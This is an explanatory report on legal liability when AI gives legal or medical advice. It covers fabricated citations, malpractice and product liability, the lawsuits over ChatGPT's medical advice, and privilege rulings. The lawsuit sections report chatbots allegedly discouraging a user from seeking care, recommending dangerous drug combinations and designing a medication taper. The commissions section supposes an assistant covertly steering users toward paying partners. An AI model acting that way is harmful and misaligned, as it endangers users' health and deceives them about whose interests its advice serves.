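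In July 2024 the American Bar Association (ABA) explained in Formal Opinion 512 how lawyers' existing duties apply to generative AI. Lawyers must understand what a tool can and can't do, protect clients' information and sometimes tell clients that they are using AI. They must correct false statements to a court, including citations to cases that do not exist. Senior lawyers must supervise how their staff use AI. Fees must be reasonable, so a lawyer who bills by the hour may charge only for time actually spent. The opinion is advisory, but most states adapt the ABA model rules it interprets, and state bars can discipline lawyers under those rules.

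According to the opinion, how much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task, and good experience with a tool may justify checking less. An article in the National Law Review objects that this contradicts the opinion's own warning that the technology is changing quickly. A tool that was reliable last week may not be after an update.

Professionals may also learn less from experience than the ABA assumes. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) describes an experiment in which 105 doctors treated 60 fictitious patients. An AI had labelled each patient as either highly or barely sensitive to a drug, but the labels were meaningless. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The doctors saw each result immediately, yet they still gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. At the end, they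 rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating for both was 50.

Charlotin's database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. It contained about 712 decisions in late December 2025, roughly 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Charlotin counted 1,352 by April 2026. The total reached 2,184 on October 10, triple the December figure, with 1,492 of the decisions in the United States, according to the legal-technology vendor Vaquill (2026).

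Penalties vary widely:

- In 2024 a California federal court fined a lawyer $2,500 and required disclosure to the state bar, according to Charlotin.
- In October 2026 a New York federal judge, who had already ended a case over a lawyer's false citations, ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*).
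- In November the European Court of Human Rights banned a Romanian lawyer over a submission full of inaccuracies and citation mistakes, as So (2026), in *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use*, reports.

Sanctions haven't stopped the practice. Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, observes that the problem has persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses. It is harder to say whether sanctions have slowed it, because lawyers' use of AI has also grown and nobody knows how many filings contain AI-written text. The database also includes people who represent themselves, whom no bar can discipline, and omits invented citations that no court noticed.

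Training and seniority do not guarantee adequate review. Brinsa's blog post *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and filed a brief with invented quotations attributed to real cases. The firm had trained more than 200 employees in AI. When the lawyer learned of the problem, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases. The court fined him $2,500.

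Lawyers can easily check whether a case exists, so these failures mostly reflect a lack of effort or time rather than ability. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new state court rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. That should help with invented cases, but less with real cases that the AI has misdescribed. Opposing lawyers also have a strong reason to look for mistakes, whereas medicine has no one paid to find errors in, for example, a patient's prescription renewal.

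### A worked example

The number of errors that reach clients equals the number of reviews times the AI's error rate times the share of errors the reviewer misses. The figures below are invented and describe a clinic where one doctor spends eight hours a day reviewing AI-written treatment decisions, each for a different patient.

| Situation | Reviews per day | AI error rate | Share of errors caught | Errors reaching patients per day | Errors per 1,000 patients |
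|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review | 50 | 4% | 80% | 0.4 | 8 |
| Better AI, more work, equally careful review | 300 | 2% | 80% | 1.2 | 4 |
| Better AI, more work, hurried review | 300 | 2% | 25% | 4.5 | 15 |
| Better AI, no review | 300 | 2% | 0% | 6 | 20 |

At 50 reviews a day, the doctor has almost ten minutes for each. When the developer halves the AI's error rate, the clinic raises the load to 300, which leaves 96 seconds per review. If the doctor still caught 80% of errors, each patient's risk of an uncaught error would halve. But if the catch rate falls to 25%, that risk nearly doubles, even though the AI has improved. The doctor would have to catch at least 60% of errors to keep patients as safe as before.

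The doctor's legal responsibility is the same in the first three rows, so a board that looked only at who approved each decision would see no difference between them. To learn how much protection the review provides, the board would need the catch rate. A clinic could measure it by adding known errors to the queue and removing any the doctor missed before they reached a patient. The example also favors reviewers by assuming that they never replace a correct decision with a wrong one.

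### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that people who work with complex automated systems can end up taking the blame when the whole system fails. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The ethnographers' organization EPIC explains that a moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of the nearest human operator. One of Elish's cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had to take over suddenly, lost control of the plane. They got much of the blame, although years of automation had given pilots little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

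The doctor with 300 reviews a day is in a similar position. The developer chose the model and the clinic set the workload, but the doctor's name is on the decision. Most lawyers who file invented citations are in a different position, because they chose to use the chatbot and could have looked up the cases.

A Delaware case from November 2026 is closer to what Elish describes. A federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over a brief with citations that AI had invented. One of them, the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for it. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on the other two and spared him, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The court considered how much control he had only after finding that he had broken the rules.

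Defenders of human review can reply that having a named, insured professional is better than having nobody. An injured patient can sue someone who can probably pay, and the board has someone who must answer its questions. Professionals who could lose their licence also have a reason to refuse an unsafe tool. Utah's waiver for named prescribers protects those doctors from being blamed for the AI's mistakes, but it also means that naming them does little for patients.

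The reply is convincing about compensation but less so about prevention, because the threat of discipline can't make a tired reviewer notice a missing test. Discipline works best when the professional can refuse the workload or stop using the tool. A medical board could help by treating it as misconduct to approve more decisions than anyone could properly review, even if no patient was harmed. That would give doctors a reason to refuse 300 reviews a day, but the board would usually have no power over the company that asked for them.

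## Malpractice and product liability: who pays when AI advice causes harm

A medical board can discipline a doctor who approves 300 AI decisions a day, but an injured patient usually has to sue to get money for hospital bills. The patient could sue the doctor for malpractice, which is negligence by a professional. A claim against the software's developer would probably be for product liability, which makes sellers pay for harm from defective products. If the patient took the advice straight from a chatbot, there is no doctor to sue, and American courts have only begun to decide what the developer owes.

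### What the injured person must prove

| | Malpractice | Product liability |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | The professional had accepted the person as a patient or client | The company sold the product, and the person was a foreseeable user |
| Fault | The work fell below the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent member of the profession would have done | The product had a defect in its design, warnings or manufacture |
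| Usual expert witness | Another member of the same profession | An engineer or software specialist |
| Causation | Competent work would have prevented the harm | The defect caused the harm |
| Losses covered | Bodily injury and, against lawyers and accountants, money alone | Bodily injury and damage to other property, but rarely money alone |

A developer's duty does not depend on a professional relationship. Doctronic denied in its terms of service that it had a doctor–patient relationship with its users. That might help it against a malpractice claim but not against a product liability claim.

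A product has a manufacturing defect if it differs from its maker's design, as a cracked scalpel does. Language models rarely have this kind of defect because every user gets the same model. Proving a design defect usually requires showing that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. California also lets plaintiffs prove one by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. A product has a warning defect if better instructions or warnings would have reduced the danger.

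The difference between judging a piece of work and judging a design matters most when the software is good. Suppose doctors miss a well-known drug interaction once in 200 cases and a chatbot misses it once in 2,000. If a doctor misses it, the patient has a strong malpractice claim, because a competent doctor would have caught it, and the doctor's success with other patients is no defence. A patient whose chatbot missed it has to find fault with the design, and the developer can reply that the chatbot makes this mistake a tenth as often as doctors do.

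The patient could still win by showing that connecting the chatbot to an ordinary drug interaction database would have caught the error at little cost. But proving this would require software experts and the company's own test results, which makes the case expensive to bring.

### Is advice a product?

Strict product liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, applies only to products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms to eat, and both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court ruled that the book's ideas and expression were not a product. It also found that the publisher, which had neither written nor edited the book, had no duty to check its accuracy.

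The court distinguished the mushroom book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, like a compass. It added that software that fails to produce the result "for which it was designed" might also be a product. A drug-dose calculator that gives the wrong dose fits that description well. A chatbot that explains what a symptom might mean is closer to the mushroom book, although its developer, unlike the book's publisher, can't say that somebody else wrote the text.

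*Garcia v. Character Technologies* gave plaintiffs a way around this problem. Megan Garcia sued after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot on Character.AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida ruled that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app rather than the ideas or expression in it. This early ruling decided only whether the case could proceed, and no appeals court reviewed it. Character.AI and Google reportedly settled with five families in January 2026, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's briefing *AI in Health Care* (2026).

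Because of *Garcia*, lawyers now write complaints about a chatbot's memory, flattery and missing safeguards, even when the harm came from one piece of bad advice. If they allege only that the answer was wrong, they invite comparison with the mushroom book, whereas alleging that the software should have stopped the conversation and sent the user to a hospital makes the claim about design. Plaintiffs can also claim ordinary negligence, which doesn't require a product, but they must then prove that the company was careless.

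### When a doctor or the FDA stands in between

Under the learned intermediary rule, the maker of a prescription drug or device usually doesn't have to warn patients if it adequately warns their doctors, because the doctor is supposed to weigh the risks for each patient. The maker of a prescribed app such as UpDoc, which calculates insulin doses, could probably invoke the rule. It is less clear whether the rule covers software that nobody prescribes, such as a diagnostic adviser that a hospital buys for its staff.

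The rule protects developers only against claims about warnings, not design. It also assumes that the doctor exercises independent judgment, which is doubtful given how often doctors in the trials followed wrong AI advice. It shouldn't protect Doctronic in the later phases of Utah's pilot, when patients may receive a drug before any doctor has seen the case.

Federal law can block a claim altogether, which is called preemption. The 1976 medical device amendments bar states from imposing safety requirements for devices that differ from or add to the federal ones, and a jury's verdict can count as such a requirement. Two Supreme Court cases involving Medtronic show when preemption applies.

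Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery after her Medtronic pacemaker failed. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let her suit proceed because the pacemaker had reached the market through the FDA's 510(k) review, which compared it with an older device without establishing that either was safe. Charles Riegel was injured when a Medtronic balloon catheter burst in his artery. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court ruled that federal law blocked his claims because the catheter had premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. Patients can still sue over a device with this approval if the company broke FDA requirements and state law imposes the same duty.

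Most AI devices reached the market through 510(k), so *Lohr* leaves their makers open to lawsuits. A chatbot that the FDA has never reviewed gets no protection from these rules either. But if a company obtained premarket approval for an AI doctor, its patients might lose most of their right to compensation. That would be reasonable only if the FDA's review were good enough to replace the threat of lawsuits, and it is hard to see how the agency could test every conversation patients might have with the product.

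### When the only loss is money

The economic loss rule generally stops people from suing in tort over a defective product that cost them money but did not injure anyone or damage other property. They have to rely on their contract with the seller instead. Courts justify the rule mainly on the grounds that financial losses can spread almost without limit and that buyers and sellers can decide in advance who should bear them.

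Many states that bar tort suits for purely financial losses make an exception for suits against professionals. Illinois, for example, allows such suits against lawyers and accountants but generally not against engineers or architects, whose clients must rely on their contracts. The exception makes sense because a lawyer's mistake usually costs the client only money. The same is true of mistakes by legal or tax software, but it isn't clear that the exception covers its users.

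Contracts offer little protection to people harmed by AI advice. In *M.A. Mortenson v. Timberline Software* (2000), a bug in a bidding program caused a construction company to bid $1.95 million too low. The Washington Supreme Court enforced a licence term that limited the company's recovery to the price of the software. The judges could reasonably expect a large contractor to protect itself, but that is much less reasonable to expect of a tenant who clicks "accept" before asking a chatbot about an eviction.

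Users have some ways around the rule. They can sue for deception or breach of warranty if the company promised results it couldn't deliver, and some states allow claims against businesses that carelessly supply false information. The ban on unauthorized practice might also help. In *Bowers v. Transamerica Title* (1983), the Washington Supreme Court held a company that had prepared legal documents without a licence to a lawyer's standard of care. If a court treated a chatbot's seller the same way, users could recover their money much as a lawyer's clients do.

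### The same $400,000 loss, twice

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks an AI system whether it is safe to take naproxen for a sore back, and the system wrongly answers yes. Taking the two drugs together raises the risk of bleeding, and the patient has a serious stomach bleed that costs them $400,000 in hospital bills and lost pay.

A small business has a $400,000 claim against a supplier that delivered faulty goods, and asks how long it has to sue. It is told six years, the state's limit for most written contracts, but the limit for sales of goods is four. The business sues in the fifth year and loses the claim.

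| Who gave the answer | The patient's injury | The business's lost claim |
|---|---|---|
| A professional alone | The doctor, usually through an insurer | The lawyer, if the business proves it would have won |
| A professional using AI | The doctor, perhaps with a share from the developer | The lawyer, with little prospect of help from the developer |
| AI used directly | The developer, if courts accept the claim | Probably nobody |

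**A professional alone.** The patient needs another doctor to testify that a competent doctor would have known about the interaction, and that testimony should be easy to get. The business can easily prove the lawyer's mistake, but it must also show that its suit against the supplier would have succeeded, a requirement known as the "trial within a trial." In many states it must also show that the supplier could have paid. If the supplier had only $100,000 left, the lawyer might owe no more than that.

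The doctor and the lawyer are both still liable when they use AI, because trusting a tool doesn't excuse them from checking for a well-known danger or confirming a deadline. The patient can also sue the developer, though the developer will probably argue that it warned the doctor. If a jury assigned the doctor 75% of the fault and the developer 25%, their shares would be $300,000 and $100,000. The lawyer could try to recover some of the money from the software company, but the economic loss rule and the contract would make that difficult.

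When the patient and the business use AI directly, the patient's whole case depends on the claim against the developer. The developer will point to its disclaimer and the warning about blood thinners on the naproxen package. A jury that found the patient 25% at fault could reduce the award to $300,000. The business has no injury or property damage. If the chatbot costs $20 a month and its terms limit liability to a year's fees, the business could recover $240.

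Replacing a professional with an AI product makes the patient's claim slower and less certain, but it could eliminate the business's claim entirely. Law and accounting also have no product regulator, so their clients can lose protection both before and after a mistake.

### How jurors judge doctors who use AI

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how jurors might judge doctors who receive AI advice. In the study, 2,000 American adults each read about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's advice on a drug dose, after which the patient was harmed. Participants judged doctors more favourably for accepting the advice when it recommended standard care, but rejecting advice to do something unusual did not protect doctors in the same way.

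*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025) tested how the use of AI affects whether people hold a radiologist liable. In one scenario, a radiologist missed a bleed in a patient's brain. About 56% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had not used AI, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and about 73% when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. Telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms made them more lenient toward the radiologist.

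Both experiments suggest that doctors take a legal risk when they overrule an AI that turns out to be right. However, the participants read short descriptions and did not deliberate as a jury, and most malpractice cases never reach a jury. This risk would give doctors who worry about being sued a reason to agree with the software, which makes their review less useful. Hospitals could reduce the problem by recording the software's error rate, so that a lawyer could later explain to a jury why disagreeing was reasonable.

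ArentFox Schiff warns that providers who "rubber stamp" AI assessments without checking them may be negligent, and that institutions have a duty to make sure the tools they authorize meet the standard of care. That standard may also change. If good doctors routinely use AI to check for drug interactions, a patient could eventually argue that it was negligent not to use it.

### Whether insurance will pay

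Someone entitled to $400,000 will collect little of it if the person who owes it can't pay. Doctors usually have malpractice insurance, but most states don't require lawyers to have it. Many older policies don't mention AI, so an insurer and a professional may disagree about whether an AI error counts as part of the professional's services. ArentFox Schiff advises health care organizations to ask their insurers about coverage before a claim arises, and to negotiate a promise from the software vendor to cover losses from the software's errors.

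Some insurers are withdrawing coverage for AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. For some professional and management policies, the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a wider exclusion that could apply to almost any use of AI. A business whose policy contains such an exclusion might itself have to pay for harm caused by an AI error.

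Insurers have good reason for caution, because they can cope with many unrelated mistakes more easily than with one mistake that thousands of customers make at once. A doctor who forgets a drug interaction might harm one patient, but a faulty update to a popular model could harm 500 in a week. At $400,000 each, that would cost $200 million.

Other companies sell insurance for AI. Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance that covers its software. The start-up Armilla began selling AI liability policies through Lloyd's of London in 2025. It assesses a model before insuring it and pays for certain losses if the model later performs worse than expected. An insurer that tests software and charges more for dangerous products does part of a product regulator's job. But it cares about claims it might have to pay, so it has little reason to worry about bad legal advice if the user can legally recover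 only $240.

### The suits over ChatGPT's medical advice

In July 2026 Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) gives his account, which no court has tested. Winters had a painful bowel and pelvic condition that several doctors had dismissed before one diagnosed it in 2024. He started using ChatGPT in June 2024, first to ask about geography and the Bible, and later about his health.

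In October 2024 he asked ChatGPT why his thigh went numb. It suggested causes, explained when to seek medical attention and told him to consult a healthcare provider. It allegedly gave such advice less often as the conversations went on. ChatGPT diagnosed him with dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and wrote him a recovery plan. When he had dizzy spells, it suggested that he stay in his recliner and treat the problem as serious only after eight to ten more episodes.

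On July 13, 2025, Winters had a massive pulmonary embolism, with clots in both lungs. Hours earlier, he had told ChatGPT about tenderness in his groin, and it answered that this was probably "not something dangerous". His doctors said immobility had likely caused the embolism.

Matthew Bergman, one of the pastor's lawyers, said in Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care* that a physician who gave such advice would be guilty of malpractice. But none of the complaint's eight claims is for malpractice. They include defective design and inadequate warnings, each under both strict liability and negligence. The complaint alleges that a careful company would have built in "hard stops" for conversations about medical care.

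The complaint also uses licensing law to support a claim of negligence. Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a court presumes that a defendant was careless if four things are true:

1. The defendant violated a statute.
2. The violation caused the injury.
3. The statute was meant to prevent that kind of harm.
4. The injured person belonged to the group it was meant to protect.

Winters argues that OpenAI violated the state's ban on practising medicine without a licence. If the court agreed and found the other conditions met, OpenAI would have to prove that it had been careful. That would help Winters greatly, because he would no longer have to establish what a careful AI developer does.

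Plaintiffs who rely on the lack of a licence have difficulty proving causation. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), New York's highest court ruled that a patient had to show that a chiropractor's treatment was unskilful. Showing that the chiropractor had practised medicine without a licence was not enough, because the lack of a licence does not itself hurt anyone. New York's legislature later changed that rule for unlicensed medical practice, and California courts never had to follow it, but OpenAI can still argue that the lack of a licence did not cause the harm.

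Winters also relies on California's law against AI that implies it has a health care licence, but this argument is much weaker. According to his complaint, the law took effect on January 1, 2026, more than five months after his embolism. The complaint also describes ChatGPT's tone as authoritative, but sounding authoritative is different from claiming that a licensed human is giving the advice.

The design claim seems stronger. According to ArentFox Schiff, OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can "degrade" during long conversations, which is close to what Winters describes. The firm also cites an Oxford randomized study of more than 1,200 people. Chatbots identified the condition in 94% of cases when researchers supplied all the details, but people who used them chose the right course of action less than half the time, no better than with a Google search. Users left out symptoms,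 and the chatbots didn't ask about them. A chatbot that asked better questions would be an obvious alternative design, though Winters would have to show that it was feasible in 2025 and would have sent him to a doctor in time.

An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and should never replace medical care (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2026). This statement may help the company argue that Winters shared the blame, but it is a weaker defense against the claim that the warnings disappeared when he most needed them.

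If Winters wins, he could collect more for pain and suffering than a patient suing a doctor could. California caps those damages in malpractice cases at $470,000 in 2026 if the patient survives, but the cap protects only licensed health care providers. He also wants the court to order OpenAI to automatically refuse requests for diagnosis and treatment, destroy GPT-4o (the model he used), and pause ChatGPT Health until outsiders have audited it. Those orders would be more like a regulator's than like an ordinary award of damages.

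A similar suit was filed two months before *Winters*, which ArentFox Schiff suggested might be the first case to combine these theories. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026), the family of Samuel Nelson, a college student who died of an overdose, alleges that ChatGPT recommended mixing Xanax with kratom, a plant-based drug, and suggested adding Benadryl. OpenAI replied that the version he had used was no longer available.

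In October the parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, also sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT practised medicine by designing a schedule for coming off her medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports that she reduced her daily dose of lamotrigine from 400 milligrams to zero before her death. Of these cases, hers comes closest to work reserved for doctors, because changing the dose of a prescription drug is an ordinary medical decision.

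A San Francisco court is handling many of the ChatGPT suits together. It coordinated the first twelve in February 2026, most of them about delusions, suicide or other psychological harm, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). *Winters* has since joined them. The group's official title, "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", describes the plaintiffs' claims, not a ruling that ChatGPT is a product. The families were still fighting the case on December 1, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026). A separate federal suit, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, is also going ahead after a judge refused in April to pause it, the Daily Journal (2026) reported.

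### What the state attorneys general want

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, 2026. Its ten counts include deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and it seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also filed suits. The eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, but each state sued in its own courts (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Courts in nine states may therefore reach different answers on much the same facts.

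The October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of falsely claiming that its products were safe, with examples that include dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. A state that cites poor tax advice in a deception suit doesn't have to overcome the economic loss rule or prove that the software was a defective product. Pennsylvania's suit against Character Technologies, by contrast, enforces a licensing law and doesn't seek damages.

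These suits can change how a company advertises and designs its chatbot, but penalties normally go to the state. A taxpayer who owes money because of bad AI advice would get some of it back only if the court or a settlement provided for refunds.

### New rules in Europe and a proposal in Congress

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive will soon settle by legislation part of what American courts are deciding case by case. It applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and makes clear that software, including AI, is a product, however the seller delivers it. Free and open-source software developed outside a business is exempt. A company can be liable for defects later caused by its updates or by its failure to supply a needed security update, and it can't use contract terms to escape liability.

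The directive also makes defects easier to prove. If an injured person has a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes proving it excessively difficult. Those rules could help Winters, who would otherwise depend on experts to explain how a language model went wrong.

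The directive doesn't fully resolve the mushroom-book problem. Its preamble says that information is not a product and gives e-books as an example. In *Krone* (2021), a newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. A reader suffered a toxic reaction, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot's answer is also information, but software produces it for one user on request. It would be strange to treat the software as a product but exempt the answers it exists to produce, though national courts may have to settle the point.

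The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses. The patient with the stomach bleed would therefore have a better claim in Europe than in most of the United States, while the business that missed its deadline would still have to rely on contract or national negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people prove negligence claims but abandoned it in 2025.

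In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would define AI systems as products and let individuals, state attorneys general and the federal government sue developers in federal court over defective design, inadequate warnings and broken promises. It would also restrict contract terms that limit a developer's liability. As introduced, its definition of harm includes financial injury, so unlike the European directive, it could help the business with the lost claim.

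Congress has not passed the bill. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and its sponsors would then have to introduce it again.

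## Loyalty, confidentiality and privilege: duties a product does not owe

Malpractice and product liability claims start with an injury, but a professional can breach some duties without injuring anyone. If a lawyer secretly takes a commission for steering a client to a particular insurer, the client may be able to claim the commission even if the policy was a good one. This is because the lawyer owes the client a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put the client's interests before the lawyer's own. A company that sells software normally owes its customers much less. It has to keep the promises in its contract and obey privacy and consumer-protection law.

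### A free assistant that earns commissions

Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer with a serious conflict of interest may not take a case unless the lawyer reasonably expects to do the work well anyway and the client agrees in writing. If the lawyer breaks this rule, a court can remove them from the case and the bar can discipline them. Doctors and accountants have different rules on conflicts.

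Suppose a company offers a free assistant for health and tax questions and earns commissions from businesses the assistant recommends. A user with back pain asks what to do, and the assistant recommends a clinic that pays the company $60 for each new patient. The same user, who is self-employed, asks how to reduce this year's tax bill, and the assistant suggests a retirement account from a provider that pays the company $100 for each new customer, although another provider that pays no commission charges lower fees.

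A doctor could not take the $60, because the American Medical Association's ethics code forbids accepting payment for a referral. If Medicare or another federal programme pays for the treatment, the Anti-Kickback Statute makes the payment a crime. Since *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), California doctors have had to tell patients about financial interests that might affect their medical judgment. Moore's doctor had been developing a valuable cell line from his tissue without telling him.

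Accountants have more freedom. Under their professional code, a certified public accountant who audits a client's accounts can't take a commission for recommending a product to that client. With most other clients, the accountant only has to disclose the commission, though some states are stricter. An accountant who prepared the user's tax return could therefore usually accept the $100 if they disclosed it to the user.

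The assistant's maker must also disclose its commissions, because the FTC can treat hidden ones as deception. In 2020 LendEDU, a website that compared student loans, agreed to pay $350,000 after the FTC alleged that it had sold places in rankings it called objective. The maker therefore faces roughly the same rule as an accountant, but users learn less from disclosure when the adviser is a chatbot. The company could train its model to favour paying partners slightly across thousands of conversations, and users couldn't detect this from any single answer.

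The Anti-Kickback Statute is an exception, because it covers companies as well as doctors. Practice Fusion gave doctors free medical-records software and took nearly $1 million from an opioid manufacturer to build in alerts that encouraged opioid prescriptions. In 2020 it agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations. The statute could also apply to the assistant's maker if Medicare paid the clinic, but not if the patient paid privately.

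### Confidentiality and informed consent

Lawyers may not reveal information about a client's case without consent, with a few exceptions, such as preventing a death. Doctors have similar duties under state law and HIPAA, the federal health privacy law that the Department of Health and Human Services enforces. HIPAA covers most health care providers, insurers and the companies that handle records for them. It doesn't cover a chatbot company that a patient consults directly, so a description of symptoms can lose HIPAA's protection when the patient copies it from a clinic's website into ChatGPT.

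The chatbot company owes whatever its privacy policy promises, and the FTC can act if it breaks those promises. BetterHelp, an online therapy service, agreed in 2023 to pay $7.8 million after the FTC alleged that it had shared users' health information with advertisers. Some states go further, such as Washington, which requires consent for many uses of health data that fall outside HIPAA. *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that members of Congress proposed a ban in June 2026 on selling health data that people enter into AI systems. A ban on sales alone would not stop a company from using the data itself.

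Tax law already treats software makers much like professionals. Under section 7216 of the tax code, a return preparer commits a crime by knowingly using a customer's tax information, without consent, for anything other than preparing the return. Treasury regulations extend this rule to companies that develop tax software. If the free assistant prepared the user's return, its maker would need consent before using the figures to promote a retirement account. The rule works for software because it protects the information whether or not the holder has a licence.

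**Informed consent.** Before treating a patient, a doctor must explain the risks, likely benefits and alternatives. In about half the states, the test is what a reasonable patient would want to know. Patients enforce the duty mainly by suing, and boards can also discipline doctors who ignore it. A product maker owes adequate warnings instead. Users also accept terms of service, but usually before asking anything, so the terms can't describe the risks of stopping a particular drug. Since 2025, California has required clinics to label clinical messages that generative AI writes, unless a licensed provider reviews them. The label discloses that AI wrote the advice but not the risks of following it.

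### United States v. Heppner

Confidentiality restricts what a professional may reveal, while privilege stops a court from forcing the professional or the client to reveal it. Privilege varies by profession, so someone who replaces a lawyer with a chatbot gives up more protection than someone who replaces an accountant. Federal courts recognize a privilege for lawyers and, since *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), for psychotherapists, but no general one for doctors, although most states have created one. Accountants' tax advice has had a limited federal privilege since 1998, which doesn't apply in criminal cases.

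Federal prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. In 2025, after receiving a grand jury subpoena and hiring lawyers, he used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to write reports on his possible defence. He typed in some information from his lawyers and later gave them the reports, but they had not told him to use Claude. FBI agents seized about 31 of these documents from his home.

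Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, ruled that prosecutors could read them. The judge gave three reasons why attorney–client privilege did not apply:

1. Claude is not a lawyer, and the privilege depends on a relationship with a licensed person who owes fiduciary duties and can face discipline.
2. The exchanges were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on them and to disclose them to third parties, including government regulators.
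3. Heppner had consulted Claude on his own initiative, so what mattered was whether he wanted legal advice from Claude, and Claude disclaims giving any.

Rakoff called the last point a closer question. It means that a disclaimer that helps a company deny practising law also weakens its customer's claim to privilege.

The judge added that if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude, the chatbot might have counted as their agent, like an accountant who helps a lawyer understand a client's finances. That is hard to reconcile with the second reason. An accountant who works for a lawyer has to keep the client's secrets, but Anthropic's privacy policy would have been the same whoever suggested using Claude.

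Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, agree with the result but reject the reasoning about privacy policies, because lawyers and clients already keep privileged documents on cloud services with similar terms. A defendant who can't afford an interpreter at $50 to $150 an hour might use an AI translator to talk to a lawyer, and could lose the privilege under the same reasoning. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the ruling by treating the chatbot as a participant in a conversation. Heppner was not communicating with a lawyer, which was enough to defeat the privilege, so the judge did not need to decide whether Claude was more like a participant in a conversation or a place to store documents.

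### Warner v. Gilbarco and the rulings that followed

Rakoff announced his decision on February 10, 2026, and published his reasons a week later. On the day of the announcement, a magistrate judge in Michigan protected a litigant's use of AI from disclosure. Sohyon Warner was suing Gilbarco without a lawyer in an employment dispute, and the company demanded all documents about her use of AI tools in the case. Patti (2026), in *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc.*, refused the company's demand.

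The Michigan order relied on work-product protection, a separate rule that shields material people prepare for litigation. Sharing material with an outsider usually ends attorney–client privilege, but work-product protection normally survives unless the material reaches an opponent or is likely to. Patti described chatbots as "tools, not persons" and found that Warner had not given up the protection by using ChatGPT. The order is limited as a precedent because Patti had already rejected the company's demand as too late, and McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) points out that the order did not address attorney–client privilege.

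Heppner also claimed work-product protection. Rakoff rejected the claim, reasoning that the rule exists to protect lawyers' thinking and that Heppner's lawyers had neither requested the documents nor put their strategy into them. Warner had no lawyer, so the only strategy to protect was her own. The federal rule for civil cases also expressly covers material a party prepares. Those differences explain much of the contrast between the rulings, but the judges also seem to disagree about the purpose of the protection. Rakoff declined to follow an earlier civil ruling from his own district that extended the protection to material no lawyer had requested.

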